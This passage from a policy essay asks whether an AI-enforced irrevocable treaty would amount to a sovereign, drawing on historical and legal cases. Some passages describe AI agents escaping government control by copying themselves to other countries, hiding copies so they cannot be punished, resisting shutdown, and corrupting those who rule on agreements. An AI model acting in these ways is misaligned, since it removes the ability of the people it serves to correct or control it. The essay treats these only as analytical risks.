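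Parties with joint control can rewrite the treaty, but they may never want to. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers people who use future technology to fix their own preferences, such as an extremist who chooses unwavering loyalty to a political party. Governments run by AI agents could give those agents a lasting preference for the treaty as it stands. Every government would still have its share of joint control, but none would use it to change the treaty. The treaty would then be locked in under the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use, even though nobody had authority over the parties. The lock-in would last only if the people who can redesign the agents also never changed their minds.

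The most doubtful claim is that an uncontrollable machine must be a sovereign. A bank's staff cannot open a time-locked vault before morning, but the lock does not govern the bank, because it makes no decisions. A treaty AI that blocked one chemical under a fixed rule would make almost none. It would have real authority if it interpreted vague clauses or ruled on emergencies.

A treaty AI would have to resist far more force than a bank's lock does. Desperate bank staff could drill through the door, but an AI that ten governments could not switch off would have to protect its electricity and its copies from all their armies at once. A machine that strong would have the means to rule as well as to enforce a ban, even if it never used them, and only its goals would hold it back.

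### Keys, delays, votes and vetoes

The parties could divide control of the treaty AI so that no small group can change it. As with the chip rules that Aarne and Petrie describe, a change could require signatures from all the states or only from most of them. If eight out of ten are enough, any three states can block a change that the other seven would use to exploit them. Under either rule, the parties can still rewrite the treaty together, but dividing control makes this harder.

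The parties could also make rewriting the treaty impossible by accident. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance per year of being lost for good, perhaps because a government collapses. If a change needs all ten keys, the chance that it is still possible after fifty years is below 1 per cent. If it needs any eight, the chance is about 18 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie would have each set of rules expire after a few months, so that every chip has to install the latest version. If the states could not agree on new rules, their chips would lock. To avoid this, a majority could have the power to extend the existing rules, or chips whose rules had expired could fall back on a basic set that always permits small computations. Such a system needs the parties' repeated consent, so it is almost the opposite of an irrevocable treaty.

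A delay is more promising because it can protect punishments while still letting the states change the terms. Suppose every change, including a pardon, takes effect two periods after the states agree on it. If one state breaches and triggers the punishment in Friedman's strategy, all ten will agree on a pardon at once, but they will still get 0 for two periods. The offender gains 3 and then loses 6 twice, so the threat deters it if 6δ + 6δ² ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 0.37. This is barely more than the 1/3 required when no pardon is possible.

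During those two periods, nobody can overrule the treaty AI, so until they end it holds the position that the argument gives a sovereign. A long delay can also do harm if the parties decide to end the treaty, because once they know the final year, the agreement may unravel backwards from that year. Deposits that the treaty AI holds until after the last day would prevent this.

Voting rules also affect whether punishments can be cancelled. When four states punish, the offender and the five other compliers each lose 4. Those six would vote to cancel the punishment, and they are a majority of the ten states, so the treaty would need a threshold of at least seven votes to prevent this. A threshold of ten would protect the punishers fully, but any single state could then block a useful amendment or demand concessions for its vote.

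Finally, the parties could give a veto to somebody outside the treaty. Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows something similar. If the parties give a third state a right and intend it to be irrevocable without that state's consent, they may not revoke it without that consent. An outsider that can only block changes is much weaker than a sovereign, because it cannot order the parties to do anything.

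But the ten states could ignore the outsider unless it had some power to stop them, and they could also buy its consent. Together they would gain 60 per period by cancelling a permanent mutual breach, so they could afford a large bribe. The treaty could pay forfeited deposits to the outsider, so that the outsider would lose money by agreeing to a pardon. But the outsider would then profit from violations and might try to provoke them.

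### Nine states out of thirteen

The Articles of Confederation required Congress and the legislatures of all thirteen American states to approve any change. Rhode Island used this rule in 1782 to block an import tax that Congress needed to pay its debts, and New York later blocked another version.

In 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation. Rhode Island sent nobody. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. It would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, through special conventions rather than their legislatures. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788, and the new government began work the following spring with eleven states. North Carolina joined later that year. Rhode Island ratified by two votes in May 1790, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

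Defending the Constitution in *The Federalist*, James Madison suggested that the Articles of Confederation were like a treaty, so that one state's breach released the others, and that the states had already broken them many times. If that argument is sound, members of any treaty with a long history of small violations could use it to escape a ban on revision. Perfect verification would make this easier by giving them a complete record of the violations.

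The nine states bypassed the unanimity rule by setting up a second government and ending their support for the first, which could not tax and had hardly any soldiers. A treaty AI with its own forces could have prevented this by treating the new government as a breach. It would also have preserved the veto of Rhode Island, which had less than 2 per cent of the country's population.

### Reversing code that nobody could stop

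Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs that no single owner can stop. In 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into an investment fund called The DAO. A program managed the fund, and the fund's terms gave the program's code priority over any explanation in words. In June somebody used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a separate account, where the program's rules required it to stay for about four weeks.

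No one had a key that could override the program, but the network ran only because people chose to run its software. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it, and most of the network switched to it on 20 July. The program's own four-week delay had given them time to organise, so a delay protects an agreement from its parties only if they cannot replace the system that enforces it while they wait.

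Some users objected that the reversal broke the promise that had made Ethereum worth using. They kept running the old version, in which the person who had taken the ether still had it. This version became a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. Both networks were still running a decade later.

Dissenting states would find it harder to keep an old treaty than dissenting users would to keep an old record of payments. Users can copy the record and run both versions, but two states cannot each enforce a different border on the same land. In the ten-state game, if six states moved to a new treaty without pollution limits, the four that stayed would each get 4 − 4 = 0 by complying, no more than if they abandoned the limits too.

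## Can permanent terms adapt to what nobody foresaw?

The world will change even if ten states keep a treaty unchanged for ever. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". They foresaw attacks from the air four years before the first powered aeroplane flew, but they could hardly have imagined what bombers would do to cities. A permanent treaty would need some way to deal with inventions and discoveries its drafters never considered.

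Cullen O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019) separates three difficulties in writing agreements before advanced AI arrives. Under uncertainty, the parties know every possible outcome but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. Under indeterminacy, they cannot list the possible outcomes, as with a die that has an unknown number of sides. Under unfamiliarity, they can name an outcome but do not know what it would be like, as when someone is certain to travel to Uzbekistan but has never been there.

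A fully contingent contract sets out what each party must do in every possible case. It can deal with uncertainty if there are few enough cases, although thirty events that may or may not happen already produce more than a billion combinations. It fails under indeterminacy, because nobody can write a clause for a case missing from the list. It also fails under unfamiliarity. The delegates at The Hague could write a clause about air attacks, but they knew too little about them to judge what it should require.

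Drafters also leave out things they can foresee, because negotiating takes time or they do not know how a court would read the clause. In one of O'Keefe's examples, it would be best to excuse a seller whose costs rise by more than 127 per cent, but a court may be unable to measure those costs. Perfect verification would not necessarily help, because it reveals breaches but not how burdensome compliance is for each state.

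O'Keefe concludes that parties who want a stable agreement may have to agree in advance to accept some decisions that people will make later with better knowledge. The parties can set standards that limit those decisions.

### Which legal tools survive

O'Keefe describes five tools for postponing decisions in this way. The simplest is an option, which lets one party accept a fixed offer later. For example, a buyer might pay $100 for the right to buy a piece of land for $5,000 at any time in the next thirty days. An irrevocable treaty can contain options as long as none of them is an option to leave. But the parties fix the offer when they sign, so an option covers only choices they have already thought of.

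Impossibility doctrines release a party when an event destroys a basic assumption of the deal. If a fire burns down a grain elevator, the contractor who was repairing it no longer has to finish. Extra expense is usually not enough. In a standard American example, a shipowner who has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver it when the Suez Canal closes, even though the voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. Treaty law has a similar rule on changed circumstances. These doctrines fit an irrevocable treaty badly because they end obligations, but such a treaty could use a milder version. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which suspends a duty only while an obstacle outside the party's control lasts. A state that lost its monitoring stations in an earthquake could stop reporting until it had rebuilt them, while remaining a party to the treaty.

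Contractual standards are deliberately imprecise terms, such as a motorcycle dealer's promise to use "his best efforts" to sell Suzuki motorcycles. Even a treaty that is irrevocable in the strong sense can use them, because their application can change while the text stays the same. However, whoever applies a standard needs something to measure conduct against. An American court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could compare conduct with the publishing industry's customs. Another court refused to enforce a promise to make best efforts to agree on a new contract, because it had no objective criteria for judging those efforts. A new technology has no customs yet, so standards may give the least guidance about the inventions that worry the parties most.

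Parties can renegotiate only the weaker kind of irrevocable treaty. Contract law usually gives parties the right to change their contract by mutual agreement, and O'Keefe notes that they usually cannot waive this right. Two companies therefore could not normally make the strongest kind of irrevocable agreement, even if both wanted to. Where renegotiation is allowed, it can fail because a duty to negotiate does not require the parties to agree. A party that has grown stronger since signing can also hold out for better terms. O'Keefe suggests that the original contract could make that party pay heavily if the talks break down.

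Finally, the parties can let a third party decide. This could be a single expert, an arbitration tribunal, or a dispute board, which is typically a panel of three neutral experts who follow a construction project from its start. An irrevocable treaty can use any of these, but the third party has to last as long as the treaty does. O'Keefe's sources advise against naming an expert before a dispute arises, since the expert may die or acquire a conflict of interest first. A treaty AI would avoid the risk of death, but somebody might tamper with it. *Law-Following AI 3* warns that a party's own AI system could illegally corrupt the people or machines that rule on an agreement, and argues that AI systems built to obey the law would reduce this danger.

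Strong irrevocability therefore rules out renegotiation and the permanent release of a party. Of the remaining tools, standards and third-party decisions are the most useful when something entirely new appears, because they do not require the drafters to have foreseen it.

### One new chemical under four treaties

Suppose the ten states have banned their pollutant by name, and chemists then invent a cheap substitute that the treaty does not mention. A state that uses it avoids the compliance cost of 4. If the substitute does as much harm as the pollutant and all ten states switch to it, each gets 0 per period instead of 6. If it does only 30 per cent as much harm, each gets 7, because the states keep most of the benefit without the compliance cost. The states would do better to ban the harmful substitute and permit the mild one, but each would switch to either if the treaty allowed it.

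| How the treaty handles the substitute | Payoff if it is as harmful as the pollutant | Payoff if it is 30 per cent as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allows whatever the text does not ban | 0 | 7 |
| Bans whatever the text does not allow | 6 | 6 |
| Somebody judges each substitute correctly | 6 | 7 |

With fixed rules, the states have to choose one of the first two rows when they sign. If the text bans only the pollutant, a substitute may make the treaty worthless even if every state complies under perfect verification. The states could still sign a second treaty against the substitute, since that would add to the first without changing it, but they could not use a second treaty to relax the first. If the banned pollutant turned out to be the only way to make a vital medicine, they could not lift the ban. A text that bans everything it does not list would cover the substitute, but it would also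 ban harmless inventions.

A broad standard might ban "any substance that seriously damages the atmosphere" and have a treaty AI apply it. If the two kinds of substitute are equally likely, an AI that always judged correctly would give each state 6.5 on average, compared with 6 from banning everything unlisted. An AI that misjudged a fraction e of each kind would give each state 6.5 − 3.5e, so it would do better than the ban on everything unlisted only if it was wrong less than one time in seven.

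The states could influence how the AI reads the standard. *Treaty-Following AI* considers writing special rules into the treaty or using the general rules of the Vienna Convention, under which interpreters give words their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. The purpose would help the AI apply the standard to a substitute that does the same damage as the pollutant, but it would help less if the substitute does a different kind of damage.

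Under delegated thresholds, a technical body may change the numbers in the treaty but not its subject. It could lower the limit on the original pollutant as soon as new measurements justified it, but it could not regulate the substitute unless its mandate also covered new substances.

Amendment by majority can deal with anything, including matters unrelated to pollution. Six of the ten states could vote to make each of the other four pay them 5 per period. The six would get about 9.3 each, and the four would get 1 each. If all ten would abandon the treaty after a refusal, the four would still pay as long as their discount factor δ was at least about 0.89. A right to leave would give the four some protection, but an irrevocable treaty doesn't grant one.

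### How the Montreal Protocol changes its own numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines delegated thresholds with ordinary amendment. Its parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. They first review the scientific and economic evidence, and the secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment.

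Adjustments need no parliamentary ratification and bind all parties, including those that voted against them. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records that they normally take effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the parties. Amendments apply only to the states that ratify them. The parties adopted both kinds of change in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments became binding on every party the following September, while each state could still decide whether to accept the amendment.

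That amendment brought in limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which many companies were using as substitutes for more damaging chemicals. Once the protocol controlled HCFCs, the parties could tighten the limit by adjustment. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened it by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the paragraph on HCFCs.

A later substitute was harder to deal with. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. A treaty AI that enforced the protocol's original purpose would have allowed them and might even have encouraged them. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut HFC use. This again required an amendment, because the parties had to decide that an ozone treaty should also protect the climate, and an adjustment could not make that change. The United States ratified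 the amendment only in 2022.

The protocol is only a partial model for an irrevocable treaty, because a party can leave on one year's notice once it has been bound for four years. A government that loses a vote on an adjustment can comply or leave. If it could not leave, the same two-thirds vote would give the majority much more power over it.

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows each party to take stricter measures than the protocol requires. A permanent treaty could contain the same rule, so that a state that noticed a new danger early could act without waiting for the others.

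### Who could change a treaty on superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence has to keep up with a technology that changes much faster. It limits the number of operations used in training, but better algorithms let developers do more with each operation. Suppose the number needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year. After five years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit, would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the 10²² at which monitoring begins. The draft would restrict research to slow this progress, but MIRI still expects to have to revise the limits.

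A Coalition Technical Body would do most of this work, testing new models and proposing changes to limits and definitions. If delay would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change certain limits immediately. Scher and colleagues specify that such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so either the United States or China could block a stricter limit. The old limit would then remain in force, which would favour whoever wants to build more, because limits in this field become weaker with time.

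The draft would also restrict developers to a list of approved methods for any training above 10²² operations, so an unforeseen technique would be forbidden until the technical body had examined it. This resembles the treaty that bans every unlisted chemical, except that here a body can add to the list. The restriction would not cover an approach that needed very little computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI came to depend less on specialised chips, the parties would probably have to update the agreement and would find it harder to enforce.

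More fundamental changes would need an amendment. MIRI explains that the council would adopt amendments by consensus and that the parties would review the agreement every three years. Other signatories could join debates if the council invited them, but they would have no vote on the council. They could still leave on twelve months' notice. If the parties removed that right and kept the rest of the draft, two governments acting together could rewrite permanent obligations for everyone else.

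### When the text stays the same but its effects shift

A treaty can also come to favour a different party without any amendment. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent, such as a jointly owned AI system, that acts for two parties with different goals and beliefs. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, where no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as each party judges by its own beliefs.

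If the parties have the same beliefs, the agent assigns each party a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum of their utilities, which are numbers that measure how much each party values an outcome. This follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights are not enough when the parties' beliefs differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this in advance, although one will end up with nothing. No policy with fixed weights can give both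 an expected 27.

In general, the agent has to multiply each party's original weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed. If the parties start with weights w₁ and w₂ and gave an event probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first party's new share of the total weight is

w₁p₁ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂).

Suppose two powers start with equal weight, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, multiplying each power's weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it does not happen, the new weights are 0.125 and 0.875.

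These weights could determine who owns what. If both powers value resources logarithmically, as Forethought assumes, an agent that maximises the weighted sum gives each power a share equal to its weight. An equal split would become three-quarters for one power and a quarter for the other once the event had happened. Both would still have had good reason to sign, because by its own beliefs the first power would value the arrangement as highly as a guaranteed 63 per cent of the resources, and the second as highly as a guaranteed 60 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the powers disagree about the odds, and at least one is mistaken.

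The treaty's text would stay the same, but the loser might feel that it was living under a different one. Critch and Russell warn that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after their implicit bets are settled. A power that had expected to do well and was left with an eighth of the resources might prefer to fight. The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes. The result does not oblige anyone to sign such a treaty, and two powers that wanted predictability could still choose a fixed split.

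The method works worst for events that nobody foresaw. If one power gave an event a probability of zero and it happens, that power's weight falls permanently to zero, even if the other power thought the event barely possible. If both gave it zero, the method doesn't limit what the agent may do. A guaranteed minimum share would protect a power that had overlooked something, but both powers would have to accept slightly less attractive bets at the start.

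### Who decides the bounds?

An irrevocable treaty therefore seems to face a dilemma. If its terms cannot change, they will probably go wrong as the world changes. If they can change, someone or something has to decide how, and no party can escape the decision by leaving. This problem would remain even if the parties never wanted to rewrite the treaty together or switch off the treaty AI.

Some terms hardly need to change. A border can stay in place for centuries, and a ban on releasing a particular virus may never become outdated. But much of the interest in permanent treaties concerns AI and space settlement, where today's categories are unlikely to last.

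One can also accept that somebody must decide and still deny that this creates a sovereign. A body that can only move a limit on training between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations cannot raise taxes or command an army. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have power over refrigerants, but nobody regards them as a world government. On this view, a treaty can adapt without creating a sovereign if the procedure for changing it has narrow enough bounds.

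How well this works depends on who decides where the bounds lie. If the text states them as numbers, little is left to decide, but the numbers can become outdated like any other fixed term. With algorithms improving by a factor of three a year, the training limit would need to fall below 10²³ after a little over two years, and the body could not lower it that far. Limits on the speed of change have the opposite weakness, since a body that could lower a limit by at most 10 per cent a year could still cut it to a tenth of its original level in 22 years.

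Bounds on a body's authority may not restrain it much if the body interprets them itself. The technical body in MIRI's draft could propose new definitions, and the definition of an AI chip partly determines which computers the body supervises. Without the council's veto, it could extend its own authority by redefining that term.

Someone else could instead be responsible for the bounds. The Montreal parties once changed their rule for adopting adjustments. Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers a strong position. The text of the amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this consumption requirement with majorities among both the developing countries and the others, so either group could block an adjustment. States were free to reject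 the amendment, so no body imposed the change on them. Under a treaty that allowed no further amendments, they would have had to keep the original rule.

A permanent treaty could let one body propose changes and a second body rule only on whether they were within the treaty's bounds. Neither could govern alone, but the reviewing body would have final authority over what the bounds meant. That power would be small if the bounds were numbers but large if they were phrases such as "similar substances", which drafters need because they cannot name what has not been invented.

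The reply is therefore convincing for changes to numbers, but less convincing for new kinds of things. Whoever decides whether an invention falls under the treaty has final authority over the parties on that question, even if the office is a minor one. A wrong ruling on a refrigerant might cost the ten states some money, but under a treaty that divided all future resources, a power could lose most of what it owned because of a wrong ruling on what counts as a resource.

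## Can the treaty bind states and AI agents that never agreed to it?

A treaty can give a court or a machine final authority over its parties, but not over a state that never signed. Bostrom's singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so the treaty would not create one if even a single outsider could build a forbidden weapon. The parties can try to bind such an outsider by law, persuade it to join, or keep it too weak to threaten them. Perfect verification helps less with outsiders because it reveals breaches, and an outsider cannot breach a treaty it never joined.

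Suppose an eleventh state stays out of the ten-state treaty. It gets 10 per period, 1 from each member's compliance, while the members get 6 each. If it joined and complied, all eleven would get 7. The members would like it to join, but joining would leave it 3 worse off.

### The rule on third states

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it, called a third state, without that state's consent. A third state is presumed to consent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but it must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. It generally cannot drop that obligation later without the parties' agreement, so it could bind itself almost irrevocably without joining the treaty.

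*Article 34*, a legal commentary, says the rule rests on the sovereignty and independence of states but is not absolute. In 1986, states adopted a similar article for treaties that involve international organisations. Its drafters hardly debated the principle itself and argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions, according to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025).

One exception is that a treaty rule can become custom, and so bind outsiders, if states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. The International Court of Justice has set a high standard for this. In 1969 Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a treaty rule for dividing the seabed had become custom and therefore bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The court disagreed, partly because too few states had followed the rule out of a sense of legal duty.

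A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it. The American lawyer Richard Baxter also noticed the paradox that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule applies to non-members. Even if a ban became custom, the treaty's inspectors and AI probably would not gain authority over outsiders, since custom rarely includes such detailed arrangements.

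A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide, by persistently objecting to it. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a norm gains this status when "a very large and representative majority of States" accepts that nobody may depart from it. A peremptory norm is the clearest way for the law to bind a state that refuses to consent, but it requires far more agreement than most treaties have, and it would suit a simple prohibition better than a limit on computing that changes every year.

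Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as is necessary for peace and security. Some lawyers, including Hans Kelsen, thought this bound non-members, while others read it only as an instruction to the UN. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia in the 1960s, Switzerland, then a non-member, said that as a neutral state it could not accept them as mandatory, but it limited its imports from Rhodesia to their earlier level.

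Nearly every state has joined the UN and promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by terrorists and other private groups. The order covers India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. A treaty's members could try to bind outsiders the same way, but any permanent member of the Council could veto the attempt.

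### Making it expensive to stay out

If the law cannot bind an outsider, the members can try to make joining the better choice. Suppose each member of the ten-state treaty uses tariffs to take 0.5 per period from every outsider. With m members, an outsider loses 0.5m by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins if m is at least seven. No outsider would choose to join a treaty with six members, but if the treaty somehow gained a seventh, all the remaining states would join.

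The Montreal Protocol used trade in this way. From 1990 its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later they banned imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992. The members also set up a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined within two years, so it is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions achieved by themselves. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits, so they depended on what a state did rather than on whether it had signed.

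The economist William Nordhaus tested a broader version for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He modelled a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and place a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries are members, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would make it $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4 per cent tariff. Most of this difference comes from trade. The United States would lose $15.6 billion a year from tariffs if it stayed out, and gain $36.7 billion a year if it joined and taxed the remaining outsiders' goods.

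| Carbon price per ton | What a tariff on outsiders achieved |
|---|---|
| $25 | 3 per cent was enough to capture all the potential gains |
| $50 | 5 per cent captured almost all of them |
| $100 | Even 10 per cent did not bring in every region |

At moderate tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to cutting emissions so deeply. Similarly, a treaty that demands too much of its members may have less influence over the world than a milder one.

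In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so members do not have to wait for others to volunteer. However, he assumed that outsiders never retaliate. A large outsider probably would, and the tariff might then hurt the members. Iverson (2024) proposed a less demanding version, in which a second tier of countries need only charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price to avoid tariffs. The only stable first tier consisted of the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieved a third of the efficient cut in emissions.

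This kind of pressure would also keep members in a bad treaty. If complying cost each of eleven members 4 and benefited nobody, a member that left would save 4 but lose 5 to the others' tariffs. All eleven would stay, although each would be better off without the treaty. In 12 per cent of Nordhaus's cases, a region ended up worse off than if the club had never existed.

A government that joins to avoid a tariff has legally consented. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state accepted it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but the article does not mention economic pressure. Although some developing countries wanted it included, the conference that adopted the convention left the article unchanged and condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration.

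### Containing those who refuse

A tariff would hardly deter a government that hoped to dominate the others, since it could stop paying once it succeeded. The draft treaty against superintelligence therefore relies on keeping outsiders from getting the means to build it. Scher and colleagues argue that this treaty must be stricter than the NPT, which states could ignore by staying out. They think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

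Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members. Members would be allowed, but not required, to watch outsiders for signs of dangerous projects and to help one another do so. If sanctions and other measures failed, any member could sabotage an outsider's AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, as long as the action was necessary and proportionate. The members would promise one another not to treat such an attack as aggression. A state would have to give up its large groups of chips before withdrawing, and could still face the same measures afterwards.

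In a separate post on non-member states, MIRI describes other ways they could weaken the treaty. Researchers might move to these states, members might secretly run forbidden projects there, and local companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. To attract non-members, MIRI proposes offering access to the coalition's computers and technical help for poorer countries. Members would ban imports of AI services from states that refused to join. Some duties would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so a citizen who joined a forbidden project in a non-member state could be arrested.

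MIRI argues that the treaty can work without every state, because outsiders' chips will wear out and the supply chain for new ones depends on a few companies. But if an outsider lost a fifth of its chips every year while better algorithms tripled what each remaining chip could do (the annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite), its effective computing power would still grow 2.4-fold a year, or about 80-fold over five years. It would stop growing only if algorithms improved by 25 per cent a year or less. An isolated state would probably progress more slowly than the whole field has, but containment depends on the ban on research as much as on the ban on chips.

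The legal basis for an attack is also weak. The members' promise not to call it aggression does not bind the state they attack, which has promised nothing. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, and argue that superintelligence could develop too quickly for states to wait. But when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. If members made an outsider sign by unlawfully threatening to attack it, its signature would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

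Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, shows that an outsider can also cooperate fully. It is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The parties could treat such an outsider almost as a member, as long as it remained willing to cooperate.

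### States that did not exist at the signing

A state that comes into being after the signing has never consented either. Under the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties (1978), a former colony is not bound by its former ruler's treaties merely because they once applied to its territory, though it can usually choose to stay in those with many parties. But a state that breaks away from another country inherits the treaties that covered the whole country. Existing borders stay in place in both cases. Only about two dozen states have joined this convention, so its rules do not settle every case.

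Human rights bodies have gone further. The Human Rights Committee holds that states cannot withdraw from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights because its rights belong to the people, who keep them when their territory becomes part of a new state. The committee therefore considered Kazakhstan bound after the Soviet Union broke up, although Kazakhstan did not ratify the covenant until 2006. Not all governments have accepted this reasoning, and the International Court of Justice has avoided ruling on whether new states automatically succeed to such treaties.

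An irrevocable treaty would need a firm rule on whether new states inherit it. If they never did, a region could escape by seceding, and a government might even divide its country to create a territory where the treaty did not apply. But if new states always inherited the treaty, people who had fought for independence would find that their former rulers had already made some of the most important decisions for them.

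When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Soviet Union had belonged to the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, so inheriting its membership would not have committed any of them to giving up those weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, the four states and the United States agreed that all four would take over Soviet obligations under the START treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons.

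Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine still had to be persuaded to keep their promise to join the NPT. In 1993 Ukraine's parliament attached conditions and denied that the promise bound the country. Ukraine joined in December 1994, after winning compensation for the nuclear material in its warheads and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. The last warheads left the three countries in 1996. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022. A new state deciding whether to accept inherited limits may therefore want stronger guarantees than Ukraine received.

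### AI agents as tools, persons and parties

New states appear rarely, but developers could create millions of AI agents in a year. How a treaty applies to these agents depends on their legal status and how much power they have.

If an AI agent is an instrument of a state, like a warship, the treaty binds the state, which is responsible for what the agent does. *Treaty-Following AI* takes this approach, arguing that the law should attribute an agent's actions to the state that deploys it. It also argues that making agents legal persons would be unnecessary and might do harm. For example, a government could blame an agent for a breach the government itself had wanted.

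An agent could instead be a legal person under a state's law, as a company is. A treaty can affect companies that have not joined it, because governments can promise to control what companies do, as they would under the draft treaty against superintelligence. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves aside agents that private actors deploy, but those agents could do the same forbidden work as a government's agents. An agent that could copy itself to a computer in a non-member state might escape its government's control within minutes.

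Finally, an agent might have its own goals and enough power to pursue them against a state's wishes. The rules on third states do not protect it, since it is not a state, but it would resemble one in practice. It would comply only if it expected to do better by complying, and the parties might have to bargain with it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts would gain more from peaceful trade with people than from conflict.

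An AI agent with hidden copies in many countries may be difficult to punish. It could do well even if the others treated it as badly as they could, so the folk theorem implies that the parties might have to offer it a lot.

### Designing agents that accept the treaty

States could avoid this bargaining by creating only treaty-following agents. If inspectors could make sure that nobody created any other kind, every new agent would comply from the start. Even an agent that became more capable than its makers might not threaten the treaty if it remained committed to the terms.

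One objection is that designing a being to accept a treaty is not the same as obtaining its consent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a future dictatorship whose people sincerely support their leader because someone designed them to. The leader would not need to watch them, but their support would not show that the regime was good. Similarly, if an agent would accept a fair treaty and an unfair one equally readily, its acceptance is not evidence that the treaty is fair.

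Philosophers disagree about whether such a design would wrong the agent. Steve Petersen argued in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that creating beings who want to serve can be permissible, since they get what they want. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) replied that AI systems with the moral status of people should have self-respect and the freedom to reject the values their designers gave them.

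Parents also shape their children's values without asking, and nobody chooses which country's laws they are born under. But parents cannot guarantee the result. Some children reject what they learned, and societies have often changed because of them. Forethought worries that people who can choose their successors' preferences may end this source of moral progress.

If AI agents have no experiences or interests, no one's consent is needed, and designing them to follow a treaty is no worse than fitting a speed limiter to a lorry. If they do have interests, their designers could first train some agents without any attachment to the treaty and ask whether they would accept it. A refusal would be useful evidence before the treaty was signed, but once the treaty was irrevocable in the strong sense, even a unanimous refusal could not change it.

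### Binding people who are not yet born

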